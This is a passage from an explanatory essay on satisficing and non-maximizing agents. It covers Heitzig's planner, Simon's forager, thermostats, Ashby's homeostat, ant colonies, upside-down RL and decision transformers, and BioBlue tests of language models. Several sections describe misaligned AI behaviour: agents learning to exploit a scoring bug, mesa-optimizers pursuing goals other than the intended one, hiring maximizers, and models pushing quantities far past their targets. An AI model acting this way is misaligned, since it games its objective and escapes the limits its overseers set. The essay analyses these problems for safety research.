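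A second variant, which rescales its target at each step while learning the ends of the ranges, often missed its targets. Early in training, it underestimated how much reward was available, so it took the highest-valued actions to reach the target. In the bandit games, it began every round by maximizing, whatever its target was, and overshot. Later in training, it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the round. An agent whose goal rules out maximizing can therefore still maximize for part of the task if its estimates are wrong.

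Subtracting past rewards from the target gave more stable results than rescaling it, even though subtraction lacks the theoretical guarantee. According to the post, rescaling is harder to learn because it needs accurate value estimates, while ordinary Q-learning works as long as the agent ranks the best action highest, even if all its estimates are wrong.

Dumas then trained two agents with different fixed values of $\lambda$ and used the agents' values as the ends of the ranges. After 100,000 training steps, both agents had settled into their final behaviour but still underestimated their rewards. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction in the bandit games and the boat race, though the method still did poorly in the other grid world. This supports the point that the ends needn't come from a maximizing and a minimizing plan. But training with a fixed $\lambda$ still involves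 finding the highest and lowest values at every step.

The experiments measured how closely agents hit their targets but did not test whether the agents did less harm than maximizers. Since many of the difficulties came from learning rather than from the goal, Heitzig switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues write that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning can work after all.

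An agent that learns by trial and error may also not know that its target is out of reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies this problem for a bandit rule that ranks machines the same way as Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's. If no machine pays as much as the target, the player never settles on one. In simulations, adjusting the target based on the evidence reduced the player's regret. Regret still compares the player with a maximizer, whereas Heitzig's agents succeed only if they hit the target. Their planner avoids the problem by checking at the start whether the target is within reach, which is also why it needs to know the range.

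### Necessary but not sufficient

To Heitzig, avoiding optimization appears necessary for AI safety but not sufficient, since a powerful agent with bad goals can do a lot of harm without optimizing. His argument that it is necessary starts from the premise that nobody can specify human welfare precisely enough for a powerful AI to maximize it safely. He adds that we may be unable to keep AI systems from becoming powerful.

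One critic replied that the real problem is a capable agent whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it maximizes. If an agent turned 10% of the world into paperclips and filled the rest with other things we don't care about, the critic argued, we would be no better off than with a maximizer. Heitzig answered that people might survive if only 10% became paperclips. But in the critic's example the other 90% has no room for people either, and a target for paperclips alone doesn't prevent that. The planner would also need other targets or a safety criterion that covers the rest of the world.

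The algorithm also doesn't stop an agent from getting others to maximize. A robot with a target of 2.5 apples could hire a maximizer to improve the bus service, as long as the robot still got 2.5 apples on average. The team has considered a rule against causing other agents to maximize, but considers it out of scope for now.

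## An animal or a thermostat that follows simple rules

Heitzig's planner has to find plans above and below its target before it can act. Many animals and machines reach a satisfactory state without evaluating any plans, by following a few fixed rules for reacting to their surroundings. They are the strongest candidates for satisficers that contain no optimizer.

### Simon's forager

Simon's 1955 paper was mainly about the chooser. In a 1956 sequel about the environment, he asked how simple an organism's choice mechanism could be and still produce roughly the adaptive behaviour we observe.

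His organism at first needs only food. It lives on a bare surface with a few scattered heaps of food, each big enough for a meal. It can see a short distance and store enough energy to last for a while. It follows three rules:

- explore at random until a heap of food comes into sight;
- walk to the heap and eat;
- rest if there is time to spare.

To calculate the risk of starvation, Simon treated the surface as a maze of branching paths that never lead back. Let $p$ be the share of branch points with food, $d$ the number of paths leading on from each point, $v$ the number of moves ahead that the organism can see, and $H$ the number of moves it can make between meals. Each move brings $d^v$ new points into view. The organism has to spot food within $H - v$ moves, because it may need another $v$ to get there. It starves if none of the new points has food, which happens with probability

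$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}.$$

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot a meal. Over those 100 moves, it sees 100,000 new points, and the chance that none of them has food is about one in 22,000. At two meals a day, it would survive for about 30 years on average. The table shows how the risk of starving before the next meal changes with the food supply and how far ahead the organism sees, with the limit kept at 100 moves.

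| Share of points with food | Sees only where it stands | Sees three moves ahead | Sees four moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.005% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

Seeing one move further ahead makes up for a tenfold drop in the food supply. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer simulation of the organism, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter a lot when food is rare. If one point in 10,000 has food and the organism can see three moves ahead, it spots a meal after 10.5 moves on average. It can cut its risk of starving to one in 10,000 per meal by storing enough energy for about nine times the average search, and to one in a million by storing enough for about 14 times.

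When a heap of food comes into sight, the organism finds the path to it with a yes-or-no check on each visible path. It doesn't compare heaps, and it has no scores to guide it while it explores, so it isn't an optimizer by mechanism in the strict sense.

Simon then added other needs, such as water. The organism keeps a separate store for each need and looks for whatever is running low. In the example, finding and reaching a meal takes about 14 moves on average, while a full store lasts 103, so there is time to look for water. The organism never has to decide how much water a meal is worth, just as Simon's job-seeker didn't have to put a price on the climate. Simon concludes in the abstract that we need not postulate a "utility function" for the organism.

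This conclusion depends on the environment. If food and water are both plentiful, the organism can meet each need in turn without a trade-off. But if the only water lies next to a predator's den, the organism has to weigh thirst against danger, and rules that treat each need separately don't determine how much risk a drink is worth. A fixed priority, such as always avoiding predators, would make that comparison unnecessary, but the organism might die of thirst. Food must also keep reappearing, or a forager that wanders at random will eventually starve, however sensible its rules are.

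Simon also did not prove that the organism can't be described with a utility function. *Foraging Theory* (1986) covers models that treat animals as optimizers under constraints, including being limited to simple rules of thumb. A bird might leave a bush after finding a fixed number of berries, or after a certain time without finding any. A biologist can calculate which waiting time yields the most food, but the bird only has to notice that the time is up. Evolution may have tuned the bird's rule, but how a rule came about is a separate question from how it works.

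Simon also turned his maze into a short story, which Club Troppo's *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reprints. Hugo lives in a castle of long rooms with one-way glass doors, through which he can see five or six rooms ahead. A few rooms contain a meal. At first he eats whatever he finds, and searching takes about three hours a day and leaves ten for idling. Then he develops a taste for white bread and ripe olives. Once he passes four tables because he doesn't like the food, walks on for three hours and eats at a fifth that is no better. Later he gives each favourite food 10 or 15 points and plans his days around the score. He walks 20 or 30 miles a day and loses weight, yet his daily scores fall. He gets some relief only when he goes back to accepting whatever he finds.

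The story illustrates Simon's argument well, though it isn't evidence for it. The same castle suits someone who wants two adequate meals a day but exhausts someone who wants the best two.

### A thermostat

A thermostat follows even simpler rules. Berrisford's *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* lists what such a regulator typically contains: receptors that sense changes, a control centre that determines the response, and effectors that carry it out. In a heated room, these are a thermometer, a switch and a boiler. The switch might turn the boiler on below 19°C and off above 21°C.

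The thermostat has a standard of "good enough" but no candidates to check against that standard, so it lacks the proposal sequence in Vaniver's definition. It still optimizes by effect, because it brings the room into a two-degree range from many starting temperatures and does so again after someone opens a window. Suppose the unheated room were equally likely to have any temperature from 0 to 32°C. It would be in that range one time in 16, so the thermostat achieves 4 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure.

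A thermostat can also go to extremes because of a faulty proxy. If someone hangs the thermometer beside an open window in winter, the boiler never switches off, and the rest of the room becomes as hot as the boiler can make it. The system has done no searching, but it has pushed a measurement towards its target at the expense of what people want. The damage stays small mainly because the boiler is weak, and the same two rules could be dangerous if they controlled a reactor.

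For the same reason, the thermostat can damage things it doesn't measure. For example, it will keep the boiler running during a gas leak. It doesn't have the other two drawbacks, because nothing in its rules could lead it to buy a bigger boiler, lock the door so that nobody can turn it off, or build a maximizer.

### Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat can't change its rules if they stop working. If an electrician wires the switch backwards, the thermostat will keep heating a warm room and letting a cold one cool. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that can recover from this kind of fault. It has four connected units, each with a moving needle whose position stands for an "essential variable", such as body temperature in an animal. Di Paolo (2006) defines behaviour as adaptive if it helps to keep such variables within viable limits.

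When a needle leaves its range, the homeostat changes some of its internal settings at random. If the new settings don't bring the needle back, it changes them again. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, it comes to rest only when its behaviour keeps the variable within the desired limits.

The homeostat follows the procedure of drawing until a threshold is met, with its settings as the candidates. If one combination of settings in 50 is stable, it needs 50 attempts on average, and its selection strength is 5.6 bits. It doesn't rank the combinations. A combination that keeps every needle near the centre counts the same as one that keeps them barely within range, and a near miss doesn't guide the next attempt. The homeostat is therefore a satisficer in the full sense, because it has candidates and a standard of "good enough", but it has no optimizer by mechanism.

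Unlike a planning program, the homeostat can test a setting only by using it. An introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares its random resets to mutations in evolution. An organism with a bad mutation dies, but a bad setting in the homeostat only leads to another reset. An animal that learned this way would need surroundings in which most mistakes aren't fatal.

The homeostat also does nothing to prevent damage outside its essential variables. If it controlled the valves of a chemical plant, it might settle on valve positions that keep the pressure in range but empty a tank into the river. It is less likely to gather resources than the satisficers that Turner and Tadepalli studied, because it chooses randomly among settings rather than among outcomes, like the Pac-Man player who presses random buttons.

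Di Paolo notes that we can regard a stable system like the homeostat as blindly obeying its nature or as showing great skill in returning to equilibrium despite disturbances. The first view fits the system's mechanism, while the second fits its effect. Ashby went further, claiming that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one move towards equilibrium. If that were true, optimizing by effect might be almost as common as maximizing some utility function. But *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that this is an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through almost all their possible states without settling down.

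### House-hunting ants

Rock ants live in small cavities, and when a colony's nest is destroyed, scouts search for a new one. A scout that accepts a site leads a nest-mate there, a slow process called tandem running. Once enough ants have gathered at the site, they start carrying the rest of the colony to it. Colonies tend to choose the better of two nests, even when it is much further away.

Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a simpler explanation for this than earlier biologists had, in which each ant has its own fixed threshold. If a nest seems to exceed it, the ant begins to recruit. Otherwise the ant keeps searching, without remembering the nests it has rejected. Earlier explanations were that scouts that visited both nests might compare them, or that scouts might hesitate longer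 before recruiting for a poor nest, giving a good one a head start.

They simulated ants that follow this rule. In an earlier experiment with real ants, 92% of those that switched from one nest to the other recruited for the good one, which looked like the result of a comparison. Among the simulated ants, which could not compare nests, the figure was 98%. The simulation also explained why ants seem to hesitate over a poor nest. If it is the only one available, they reject it, keep searching, find it again and eventually accept it. When a better nest is also available, they tend to find and accept that one instead, and the difference in delay disappears. Golman, Hagmann and Miller say that the speed of recruitment depends on the quality of a site, but Robinson and colleagues point out that all the evidence for such delays comes from experiments with only one new nest.

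They then tested real ants by attaching tiny radio tags to 752 workers from six colonies and offering each colony one dark nest, which rock ants prefer, and two bright ones, all at the same distance. They looked for ants that had visited the good nest and then a poor one, but found only 20, since most ants that find a good nest start recruiting for it. An ant that compares nests should tend to go back to the good one, while an ant that follows the threshold rule should be just as likely to discover the other poor one. Eleven of the 20 returned to the good nest and nine discovered the other poor one.

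With 20 ants, this test could detect only a strong preference. If ants returned to the good nest 70% of the time, an experiment of this size would usually miss the preference. A second test also supports the threshold rule. The eight recruiters that found the good nest first had typically visited only that nest before recruiting, while the five that found a poor one first had typically visited two. An ant that samples several nests and picks the best should visit the same number whichever it finds first. But Robinson and colleagues could not rule out that the nests an ant has seen influence its threshold, because a model with this feature gives almost the same results.

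We can use the simulation's figures to show how thresholds produce a good collective choice. The ants' thresholds average 5, the poor nest has a quality of 4 and the good one 6. Thresholds vary between ants, and each ant's assessment contains some error, so on average an ant accepts the good nest on 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%. To simplify, suppose that each visit is equally likely to be to either nest and that these probabilities apply to every visit, regardless of earlier ones. Then 76% of scouts eventually commit to the good nest. If 21 scouts choose independently, there is a 99.5% chance that most of them choose the good one.

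The build-up of ants at each site works in a similar way to counting votes, though real colonies don't count them. As Golman and colleagues describe, recruits become recruiters themselves, so a site that gains supporters early gains more of them later. This can also spread early mistakes, because the scouts' choices are no longer independent.

So a colony can reliably pick the better nest even though no ant has compared the two. The colony optimizes by effect. It also comes close to optimizing by mechanism, because the number of ants at each nest acts as a rough score and attracts more ants. Each ant is only a satisficer, so finding no optimizers among a system's parts doesn't rule out that the whole system is one.

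How well the colony chooses depends on how the nests' quality compares with the thresholds. The table applies the same simplified calculation to other pairs of nests.

| Quality of the two nests | Acceptance of the worse nest | Acceptance of the better nest | Scouts committed to the better nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.02% | 1.7% | 99% |
| 4 and 6 | 24% | 76% | 76% |
| 8 and 10 | 98.3% | 99.98% | 50.4% |

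When both nests are excellent, almost every scout accepts the first one she finds, so the colony picks the better nest little more often than chance. When both are bad, the colony is very good at picking the better one, but it takes more than 100 visits on average before a scout accepts either. So the colony behaves like an optimizer when the nests are mediocre and like a satisficer when they are good. Robinson and colleagues likewise limit their explanation to nests that differ strongly in quality.

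### New tasks

All these systems rely on surroundings that suit their rules. The thermostat is useless in a heatwave, and Simon's forager would starve if its food were buried. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, illustrates the point with an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated because the beach is, not because the ant has a complicated plan. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, notes that Simon had already likened his organism in 1956 to the robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist whose small machines steered by light and touch. Miłkowski reads Simon as explaining behaviour by both the environment and whatever in the organism stays the same across environments.

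The homeostat is more flexible, since it can cope with any disturbance for which it has a suitable setting. But random resets become impractically slow as the task grows. Suppose the machine resets all its units once a second, each unit has an even chance of being right, and all must be right at the same time. Four units take 16 seconds on average, 20 units take 12 days, and 40 units take about 35,000 years. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot imagined by Ashby that uses a homeostat to seek out bright light, and found that it took longer with more units.

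The time falls sharply if each unit can find its own setting independently. Twenty units that settle one after another need two resets each, so they take 40 seconds instead of 12 days. But whether the units can do this depends on the task. Taps that fill separate baths can be set separately, but the hot and cold taps of a shower can't, because both affect the temperature of the same water.

If the units affect one another, the machine could save time by measuring how close it is to success and keeping changes that bring it closer. It would then be a hill-climber, and so an optimizer by mechanism. A rule-follower may still be able to handle an unfamiliar task without such a search. For example, a forager that approaches anything that smells sweet may do well on an island it has never seen, if sweet things there are edible.

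A designer can also write new rules for each new environment. Someone who knows the room will need cooling in July can add a fan and a rule for switching it on. But finding good rules may require a search through many candidates, and the machine will fail in any situation the designer didn't foresee.

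## A trained model that is asked for a given score

A designer sets a thermostat's rules, the homeostat finds its settings by trial and error, and a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. If each example is labelled with the score it earned, the network can learn which behaviour goes with which score. A user can then ask for a score that is merely good enough.

### Learning backwards from the result

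In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action. This reverses Q-learning, which predicts the reward for an action. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working method.

As an example, take a delivery robot that learns from 1,000 recorded shifts of human couriers.

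| Parcels delivered | Shifts | Began by bicycle | Began by van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| 40 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 60 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a recorded shift and a moment in it at random.
2. Note the situation and what the courier did next.
3. Count the parcels the courier delivered from then on, and the time left in the shift.
4. Adjust the network so that, given this situation, this number of parcels and this much time, it assigns a higher probability to what the courier did.

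To use the network, someone asks for 40 parcels in eight hours. The network gives a probability for each action, and the robot picks an action at random according to those probabilities. If it delivers five parcels in the first hour, the next request is for 35 in seven hours, and so on until the shift ends.

In the records, half of the shifts with 40 parcels began by van, so the robot takes the van half the time. A maximizer would always take it, because van shifts delivered 42 parcels on average and bicycle shifts only 25. The robot estimates only how often couriers who ended up with 40 parcels chose each vehicle, not how many parcels either vehicle would deliver. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows the function that makes this estimate to be a random forest, a collection of flowcharts made of yes-or-no questions, instead of a neural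 network.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, which applies the same idea to a fixed set of records, using the type of network behind today's language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller and simpler network does about as well on most of the usual test tasks, so the method's success seems to come mainly from the requested score. Dima and colleagues list the decision transformer among designs that don't aim to maximize, though they consider a single score too restrictive for many applications.

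A request for exactly 40 parcels is closer to Heitzig's targets than to satisficing, since a satisficer would also accept 60. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) trained agents on commands that specify how the score should relate to a given number, so a command could mean "at least 40". The agents learned to follow such commands in a simple bandit problem and in CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart.

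### What the robot copies

A perfect model of this kind does conditional sampling, which means it acts as if it had drawn recorded shifts until one had the requested score, then copied that shift. If chance plays no role and the model's memory covers the whole shift, it has a limit like a quantilizer's. One recorded shift in ten delivered 60 parcels, so a request for 60 makes no course of action over the whole shift more than ten times as likely as in the records, however many choices the shift contains.

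This gives some protection against a flawed score. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, where the harmful plan scored 1,000 and the harmless ones scored at most 100, a request for 80 would never produce the harmful plan, but a request for 1,000 always would.

But a moderate score doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour. Some couriers may have delivered 40 parcels because they drove carefully, and others because they sped until they crashed partway through the day. The robot copies each kind of driving about as often as it occurred among couriers with that score. It also copies any damage that the parcel count leaves out, and it gathers resources about as often as those couriers did.

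*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains a further problem: when outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high score favours actions that might turn out very well over actions that do well on average. Suppose a depot robot can always deliver 40 parcels by road. By ferry it can deliver 60 if the ferry runs on time, which happens one day in ten, and none otherwise. Every recorded shift with 60 parcels used the ferry, so a robot asked for 60 takes the ferry every day and delivers six on average, while a robot asked for 40 takes the road and delivers 40.

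### How closely results follow requests

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether a trained agent adjusts its behaviour to the score requested or just repeats the best behaviour it has learned. They asked it for various scores in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and averaged 100 attempts for each. The correlation between requested and achieved scores was about 0.98. An agent that always achieved half the requested score would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation doesn't show that the two scores were equal. Some other agents failed to produce very low scores on request.

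The researchers had difficulty getting the request to affect a network's output. When they simply added it to the other inputs, the results were inconsistent. They had more success with networks in which the request multiplies other signals, which gives it a strong influence on the output.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured the gap between requested and achieved scores on nine datasets from three simulated walking and running robots. They requested scores across the whole range, made 30 attempts at each, and calculated the root mean square of the gaps. An expert scores about 100 on their scale. The table compares these root-mean-square errors with the scores the methods reach when asked for a high score.

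| Method | Average error | Average score on high requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 21.4 | 76 |
| QT | 34.2 | 90 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90 |
| Q-Align DT (Yang and Zhang's method) | 9.0 | 95 |

The decision transformer did especially badly with HalfCheetah, a running robot. On one HalfCheetah dataset, it scored 42.6 when asked for high scores, and its error was 29.2. A model that ignored the request and always scored 42.6 would have an error of about 30 if the requests ran evenly from 0 to 100. So the request made practically no difference on this task.

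QT and QCS add a second network that estimates the value of each action, and they train the model partly to choose actions with high estimates. This raises their top scores but makes them worse at delivering lower scores on request. Yang and Zhang instead raise or lower the requested score slightly during training and penalize the model if the estimated value of its action moves in the opposite direction. Their method had the lowest average error, though another variant of the decision transformer was more accurate on two of the nine datasets.

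More data would help only slowly. Yang and Zhang cite a theoretical bound on how far results fall short of requests. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The same errors affect safety limits. Some decision transformers can be asked for both a reward and an amount of harm, such as a number of collisions. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that such models could exceed the requested harm, stay needlessly far below it, or do both at different settings. A user who asks for at most ten collisions may therefore get more.

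Some requests can't be met exactly by any single action. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) calls a target feasible only if some available action has an expected total equal to it or arbitrarily close to it. By this definition, 3.75 apples isn't feasible for Heitzig's robot at the market, although his planner reaches it on average by randomizing between two purchases. A model that copies records gets the right mix of purchases only if the records contain it.

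### Asking for more than anyone has achieved

No courier in the records delivered 80 parcels, so a model asked for 80 has no example to copy. A neural network still produces an answer by extending the patterns it has learned, but the answer may be poor.

Srivastava and colleagues use such requests to make their agents improve. Training starts with random behaviour and keeps only the best episodes so far. The agent is then asked for a score between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. If those episodes average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the requested score lies between 50 and 60. Successful attempts are added to the stored episodes, and the requested scores rise.

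In tests, developers often request a very high score to get the model's best performance. Yang and Zhang warn that this can make ordinary models behave erratically. They prove that under certain conditions, including data that cover every possible action, their own model instead becomes a maximizer as the requested score grows without limit, choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

The same network can thus aim for 40 parcels when someone asks for 40 and maximize when someone asks for a million. Unlike with Heitzig's planner, a user can make it maximize just by typing a large number, without editing the program or knowing the top of the range. The network's estimates may also be wrong, so a very high request again risks extreme solutions that score well on a faulty proxy.

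### An optimizer in the system's past

The delivery robot compares no candidates while it works, but like Carey's imitation networks, it needed an optimizer by mechanism to reduce its prediction errors during training. One could therefore object that the optimization has only moved to an earlier stage.

The optimizer has moved, and this matters because a system produced by a search doesn't necessarily search when it acts. It can have an optimizer in its origin without having one in its operation. Examples are the bottle cap and the house seller whose brother calculated her threshold. Neither can use the earlier search to deal with a new situation, so if the market changes overnight, the seller still has the old threshold.

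The goal of the earlier search also matters. Training on the couriers' records minimizes prediction error, so a shift with 20 parcels is as useful an example as one with 60. Srivastava and colleagues' method, however, favours higher scores, because it keeps only the best episodes and then sets higher targets. Like the cross-entropy method, it selects again in every round. If the game contains a bug that gives 1,000 points and the agent stumbles on it, the method will keep that episode and train the agent on it. The finished agent will have learned how to use the bug, even if it never uses it when someone asks for 40 points.

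Evolution optimizes by selecting for reproduction, and it has produced both rock ants that follow a fixed threshold and people who compare plans. So we can't tell from a system's origin whether it searches when it acts.

### Training that produces a searcher

Training might produce a network that searches internally, just as evolution produced people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. It would be an optimizer by mechanism, even though nobody wrote a search into the program.

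They give two main reasons why this might happen. A search can handle situations that didn't occur in training, whereas a collection of memorized reactions may not. A search can also produce complicated behaviour compactly, which is useful if the network has limited capacity. If the delivery robot trains on records from one small town, it can memorize which turn couriers take at each corner. If it trains on a million towns, it can't memorize them all, and the most accurate way to predict the next turn may be to work out a route on the map, as the couriers did.

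This applies even though the training only rewards imitation, because a network may have to plan in order to accurately predict examples that come from people who plan. But training on a task that needs only quick reactions puts little pressure on a network to develop a search, and a network with few layers can do only a little searching.

An internal search would undermine the protection that copying provides. The limit of ten in the courier example holds only if the model reproduces the records accurately. A network that searches for any plan delivering 60 parcels might find one that no courier ever tried.

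The model's goal also might not be to deliver the requested score. If almost all the training examples come from top performers, "deliver the requested score" and "score as high as possible" predict nearly the same actions, so training can't distinguish well between them. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who want many other things and use contraception. In the LunarLander test, however, one agent could still deliver low scores after training mostly on high ones.

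Such tests don't show how a network produces its behaviour. Researchers could block a road and see whether the robot finds a detour at once, as a route planner would. But a robot whose records include many blocked roads might have learned the right reactions without planning. As with the kettle shopper, behaviour alone can't show which is happening, so researchers would also have to examine the computation inside the network.

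### Telling a language model to keep a quantity steady

A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. A user can tell it in words to keep a quantity near a target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether it does. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran ten trials of 100 steps for each of four tasks:

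- harvest a resource that regrows, without depleting it;
- keep one quantity near a target despite random fluctuations;
- keep two independent quantities near their targets, again despite fluctuations;
- divide a limited harvest between two goods, each of which is worth less the more one already has.

At every step the model received the current amounts and its reward, which fell if a quantity overshot its target. Both models handled a single quantity well. In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini fell into needless cycles. At the end of one trial, GPT-4o mini was still harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in turn, although the stock had reached 20 and allowed a larger harvest.

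The most striking failures came with two quantities. The table shows some of the trials that Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected as illustrations.

| Task | Model | Failure begins | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One quantity is 227 above its target of 100 |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 8 | One quantity is 10,978 above its target of 100 |
| Two goods | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | 1,076 of one good, 154 of the other |
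| Two goods, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | 1,105 of one good, 125 of the other |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures start at different steps and some trials favour the first quantity and others the second. That is a good reason not to average the amounts, but one could still count the failed trials. They report that some trials succeeded to the end, that models which went wrong usually didn't recover, and that the hint helped considerably. With ten trials, a count would give only an imprecise failure rate. If five failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

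### Maximizing or continuing a pattern

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the failures as resembling runaway optimizers, but they don't claim to know the mechanism. They suggest four explanations:

- The model continues the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following the instructions.
- It falls back on a habit of treating more as better, which it picked up in training.
- Its training added up different goals linearly, so it neglects balance.
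- Long, repetitive sessions shift its internal state towards erratic behaviour.

The third explanation fits the task with two goods. If the value of each good equals its amount, ten units of one good are worth as much as five of each. If it is the square root of the amount, five of each are worth about 4.5 and ten of one only about 3.2. But this doesn't explain why a model would push a quantity far past a target when doing so lowers its reward.

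The trial that ended 10,978 above target supports the first explanation. From step 31, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. It had reached 80 when it was interrupted at step 46, then resumed with 85 and was still adding five at a time when it reached 325. A text predictor might well continue a series like this, but an agent that wanted as much as possible would have little reason to go up in fives. In the trial that failed at step 42, the model later counted down from 10 to 3, which also fits a text predictor better than a maximizer.

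A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation, but doesn't settle why the failures occur only with several objectives. One could test the explanation by removing the earlier answers from the model's input, since the tasks don't require them. If the runaway growth stopped, the pattern of earlier answers would be the likely cause.

Pihlakas and colleagues cite related experiments by others. Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that language models tend to repeat actions that occur often in their input, which supports the first explanation. In Vending-Bench, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, language models ran a simulated vending machine, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. This confirms that models of that period could fail on long tasks, but not that they drift towards maximizing. Neither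 experiment repeats the BioBlue tasks, and BioBlue's results for two small models from 2024 tell us little about how often newer ones would fail.

An instruction to stop at "enough" is weaker than a rule that enforces it. GPT-4o mini could keep both quantities near their targets for 41 steps and then lose control of one. A few lines of code could have prevented this by blocking any consumption that would take a quantity past its target. That limit would hold whether the model was maximizing or just counting in fives.
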